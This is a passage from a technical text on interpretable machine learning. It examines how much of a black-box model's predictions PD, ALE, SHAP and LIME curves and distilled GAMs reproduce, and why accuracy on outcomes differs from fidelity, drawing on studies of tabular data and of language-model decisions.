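Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, applies the same formula to a PD function. Let PD_S be the PD function for a set S of features and μ the average prediction. Then the "explainability" of the model by that function is

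Υ(S) = 1 − E[(f − PD_S)²] / E[(f − μ)²]

In a random forest for Boston house prices, Υ is 0.51 for the curve for the share of lower-status residents and 0.41 for the curve for the number of rooms. The values for all 15 single-feature curves add up to 1.25. With independent features the total could not exceed 1 in a large sample, so several of these curves must describe the same variation. The joint surface for the two leading features has an Υ of 0.76. A joint function of six features reaches 0.93 but cannot be plotted. Szepannek does not specify what value would be sufficient.

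Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl proposed interaction strength (IAS) to measure how much of a model its ALE curves fail to reproduce. As Selbæk and Hammer describe it, IAS is the error of the summed curves relative to the variation in the model's predictions. With squared errors, IAS equals 1 − R².

If the features are independent, these measures agree. The single-feature values of Υ add up to the R squared of the best additive approximation, and IAS is 1 minus that figure. With correlated features they can differ widely, as two of the earlier black boxes show:

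| | x₁ + 3x₁x₂, independent features | x₁x₂, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the best additive surrogate | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| R² of the summed PD curves | 0.10 | 0 |
| R² of the summed ALE curves (1 − IAS) | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Υ for x₁ alone | 0.10 | −0.39 |

As the x₁x₂ column shows, a low score for the PD curves doesn't mean that every additive surrogate would fail.

### Predictions rebuilt from curves alone

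Selbæk and Hammer measured how much of a black-box model its curves reproduce, using 13 public data sets of 270 to 8,192 rows on subjects such as wine quality, concrete strength and spam. On each data set, they trained boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, using 20 random splits into training and test rows. They rebuilt each prediction by adding up the heights of the features' curves and a constant to correct the average, without fitting anything else.

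Besides PD and ALE, they tested SHAP, which computes Shapley values, and LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model around it. Both methods produce numbers for individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer turned these into curves by averaging them within 20 ranges of each feature. The figures below are averages over the data sets and the four kinds of model:

| Source of the curves | R² with the black box | R² after rescaling each curve | R² with shuffled curves |
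|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.70 | 0.81 | −0.65 |
| ALE | 0.71 | 0.81 | −0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.42 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.76 | −0.22 |

Someone who adds up the heights of the PD curves therefore misses about 30% of the variation in the black box's predictions. PD's gain from rescaling fits the earlier evidence about correlated features. LIME gains most because its local models shrink their coefficients towards zero, which makes its curves too flat.

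SHAP beat PD on 12 of the 13 data sets. The black box x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.8 between x₁ and x₂, shows how this can happen. The Shapley value of x₁ for one case is x₁x₂/2 − 0.4. Averaging this over real cases with x₁ = v gives the curve 0.4(v² − 1), while the PD curve is flat. The ALE curve is the same as the SHAP curve here, so the example cannot explain why SHAP also beat ALE by 0.085 on the real data.

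As a control, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled each curve, keeping its heights but assigning them to the wrong feature values. The rebuilt predictions became worse than a constant, so the score depends on the shapes of the curves. The size of the drop is less informative, because if a shuffled sum is unrelated to the model's predictions, its R squared is minus its variance divided by the variance of those predictions. The score therefore drops least for LIME, whose curves are flat.

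Another control replaced the explanations with rough conditional-mean curves, made by averaging the black box's own predictions in each range of a feature. After rescaling, these curves reached an R squared of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for PD. The difference is statistically significant but small, so a simple table of average predictions provides much of the same information as the rescaled PD curves.

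A flexible GAM distilled from the same black boxes could represent any curves, including the rescaled SHAP curves, so its average R squared should be at least 0.82, apart from estimation error. Interactions would then account for at most 18% of the variation, on average over these data sets.

The averages make PD look somewhat better than it is, however, because Selbæk and Hammer dropped a data set of telescope readings. On that data set, the predictions rebuilt from PD for the support vector machine were so bad that they dominated every average. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that dropping it removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

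The R squared also depends on the scale of the predictions. They explained classifiers in probabilities, but tried log-odds on one data set. There, 60% of the predictions were exactly 0 or 1, so their log-odds were infinite and had to be capped. The R squared of the PD curves was −2.11, entirely because of how they had capped these values.

They also tested whether R squared is a good measure of explanation quality, by damaging curves and checking whether each of six measures gave the intact version the better score. R squared did so in 97% of comparisons. Faithfulness correlation, which compares attributions with the change in the prediction when features are replaced by their averages, did so in 98%, which is not a significant difference. Complexity and sparseness, which measure how few features an explanation concentrates on, gave the damaged version the better score about two times in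 three, so a good score on either should not be treated as evidence of fidelity.

### Why accuracy on outcomes is a weaker test

Selbæk and Hammer also scored the rebuilt predictors on the original outcomes of the eight classification data sets:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 |
| PD curves | 0.890 |
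| Linear model trained on the outcomes | 0.883 |
| ALE curves | 0.870 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 |

The AUC of the PD curves is only 0.027 lower than that of the black boxes, a much smaller loss than an R squared of 0.70 suggests. The two figures cover different sets of data, but the contrast would not be surprising even on the same data, because errors that leave the ranking of the cases unchanged do not affect AUC.

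Chance in the outcomes hides errors as well. For any outcome Y,

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − f)²] + E[(f − g)²] + 2·E[(Y − f)(f − g)]

If the black box f predicts the true average outcome for every case, the last term is zero. Suppose its predictions have a variance of 1, the surrogate reproduces them with an R squared of 0.80, and chance adds a variance of 3 to the outcomes. The mean squared error is then 3.0 for the black box and 3.2 for the surrogate. The surrogate's root mean squared error is only about 3% larger, even though it misses a fifth of the variance in the black box's predictions.

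The surrogate can be more accurate than the black box. If the interactions it leaves out were all learned from noise, the errors in this example are reversed, to 3.0 for the surrogate and 3.2 for the black box, while the surrogate's fidelity is still 0.80.

Selbæk and Hammer conclude, against Rudin, that combining an accurate black box with explanations works well, because it keeps the black box's accuracy and the explanations are nearly as informative as an interpretable model. The AUC figures show that the curves retain most of the information needed to rank cases. But someone who wants to know what the black box predicted for a particular applicant needs a surrogate with high fidelity. An analyst who only wants an additive account of the outcomes can get a slightly better one by training the spline model directly.

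### Data sets with and without important interactions

An average over 13 data sets hides large differences between them. Tan and colleagues distilled GAMs from neural networks on five data sets, with these results:

| Data set | Measure | Network | Distilled GAM | GAM with pairwise terms | Distance of GAM from network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | Error | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
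| Loan scores | Error | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 1.74 |
| Telescope readings | AUC | 94.06% | 90.75% | 90.75% | 1.78 |
| Pneumonia | AUC | 82.18% | 82.24% | 82.23% | 0.35 |
| FICO credit | AUC | 79.37% | 79.42% | 79.44% | 0.15 |

The errors and distances are root mean squares. The distances come from the 2018 version of the work, and those in the last three rows are in log-odds. The networks had two hidden layers and are weak compared with today's best models, but the comparison tests how well a GAM copies a given network, whether or not that network is the best available.

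On the bicycle data, the GAM's squared error exceeds the network's by 0.82, and its squared distance from the network is 0.85. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore extra error, so the interactions the GAM left out were real. The most obvious one is between the hour and whether it is a working day. Adding pairwise terms to the GAM removes about three-quarters of the extra squared error. Some of the rest probably comes from interactions among three features, since Tan and colleagues found that the hour and the working day also interact with temperature.

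On the loan data, only about 60% of the squared distance between the GAM and the network became extra error in the GAM. The GAM did not reproduce some of the network's mistakes, which offset the rest.

On the credit data, the gap is almost zero on both measures. A difference of 0.15 in log-odds changes a probability of 50% to about 54%. On the pneumonia data, the GAM's AUC is slightly higher than the network's, but its typical distance of 0.35 from the network would change a predicted risk of 10% to 7% or 14%. On the telescope data, the GAM's AUC is only 3.3 points lower than the network's, but its typical distance from the network would change a probability of 50% to 86%.

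In an extreme case from the same study, Tan and colleagues built curves for a smaller network trained on the telescope data. They multiplied each feature's value by the network's slope at that point and averaged the products. Sixteen of the slopes were above 1,000 or below −1,000. The resulting predictions were typically 35 log-odds away from the network's, but their AUC was still 84.5%.

High fidelity is also easier to reach when the black box is simpler. A network with eight hidden units predicted bicycle rentals less accurately than a larger network (an error of 0.60 versus 0.38), but its distilled GAM matched it more closely (a distance of 0.64 versus 0.92). That GAM was no better at predicting rentals than the one distilled from the larger network (an error of 1.00 versus 0.98). Judging explanations by fidelity alone could therefore lead a team to prefer the less accurate network.

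Even a faithful surrogate can predict outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) distilled a network that predicts medical insurance costs into a linear model. This surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained on the costs. If the network's errors had no linear relation to the features, the two linear models should have been about equally accurate. The difference suggests that the network made systematic errors, which the surrogate reproduced, although sampling noise may also have contributed.

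### Rare groups and shifted data

R squared is an average over all cases, so it can be high even when the errors in a small group are large. If a surrogate has an R squared of 0.95 and all its errors fall on 2% of the cases, its mean squared error in that group is 2.5 times the variance of the black box's predictions. For the bicycle model, the typical error in that group would be about 2,400 rentals. The French driver discussed earlier, whose predicted claims fell by 30% under the surrogate, belonged to a small group with large errors.

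The obvious remedy is to report fidelity separately for each group that matters. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites researchers who calculate fidelity for each class when one class is rare. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the share of test cases where the fit is acceptable and marking the regions where a surrogate for the whole model is unreliable.

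R squared within a group is hard to interpret because it depends on how much the predictions vary there. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes, and distilled it into a linear model. The surrogate's R squared was about 0.65 in that range but 0.29 in the poorest tenth of districts. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to more strongly nonlinear predictions in the poorest districts. But the surrogate's error on actual prices exceeded the network's by 0.13 there, compared with 0.20 in the middle range, so R squared may have dropped partly because predictions vary little among poor districts. Reporting the typical distance between the two models' predictions alongside R squared would help to settle this.

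In the richest tenth, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was again an R squared of about 0.65, but this time the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, with an error of 0.84 compared with 0.93.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* notes that the cases used to measure fidelity need not come from the distribution used to fit the surrogate. When the features have a correlation of 0.8, the best additive surrogate of x₁x₂ reproduces 95% of the product's variation. If the same surrogate is then tested on cases in which the features are independent, its R squared falls to −1.59, even though each feature taken alone has the same distribution as before. An analyst who expects the population to change should therefore measure fidelity on cases like the future ones.

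### Similar predictions for different reasons

Two models can also agree closely on every common case while using different features, as the earlier models based on temperature and feeling temperature did, with an R squared of 97.6%. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) provide a larger example from language models in *Surrogate Fidelity*, which examines when researchers can study an open model to learn about a closed one. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, recorded each model's log-odds for its answer, and measured how the log-odds changed when they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between the predictions but only 0.45 between the effects of the deletions.

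Part of the agreement on predictions comes from both models answering correctly. For one pair, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 among questions where one of the two answers was correct and 0.35 among those where the other was. When both models answered correctly, the usual pattern reversed, and they agreed more on the effects of deletions than on the remaining differences in confidence. A large, easy difference, such as the one between summer and winter rentals, can inflate the R squared between a black box and a GAM in the same way. Calculating R squared within each season would remove that effect.

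Chlenski and colleagues compared existing models, none of which had been trained to imitate another. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted additive surrogates to language models' choices. Each problem offered two options, such as two drugs, described as low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was better on everything. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, made choices about drugs, public policies and software. The surrogate was a logistic regression:

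log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ · (level of attribute j in A − its level in B)

Freedman and Toni call the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice its driver. They compared this surrogate with two others. One was also additive but had separate coefficients for differences of one and two levels. The other was a lookup table over combinations of differences. It could represent interactions, but it had few examples of most combinations and relied on predictions from the additive model with separate coefficients.

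| Surrogate | Held-out choices predicted correctly | Same driver as the first surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, one coefficient per attribute | 80.4% | |
| Additive, two coefficients per attribute | 80.5% | 95.8% |
| Lookup table | 80.6% | 92.9% |

The surrogates fit almost equally well, but they differ on the drivers in 4% to 7% of cases, and for drugs the first surrogate and the lookup table differ in 11%. These figures probably understate how much equally good surrogates can disagree, because the three are closely related and the attributes varied separately. The disagreement could be much larger with features as strongly correlated as the two bicycle temperatures.

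A score of 80% is also close to the estimated maximum for a deterministic surrogate. When the same problem was repeated and presented in different orders, the models' answers agreed only 73% of the time. By a rough calculation, a rule that gives each problem a single answer could have matched at most about 84% of the choices. Much of the remaining error is therefore randomness in the black box.

When asked for the most important attribute, the language models named the first surrogate's driver in 61% of cases. Disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model's answer or the surrogate is wrong, so Freedman and Toni changed the inputs. In 314 cases where the two differed, deleting the surrogate's driver from the prompt changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. An analyst whose surrogates fit equally well but have different drivers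 can run the same test on the black box.
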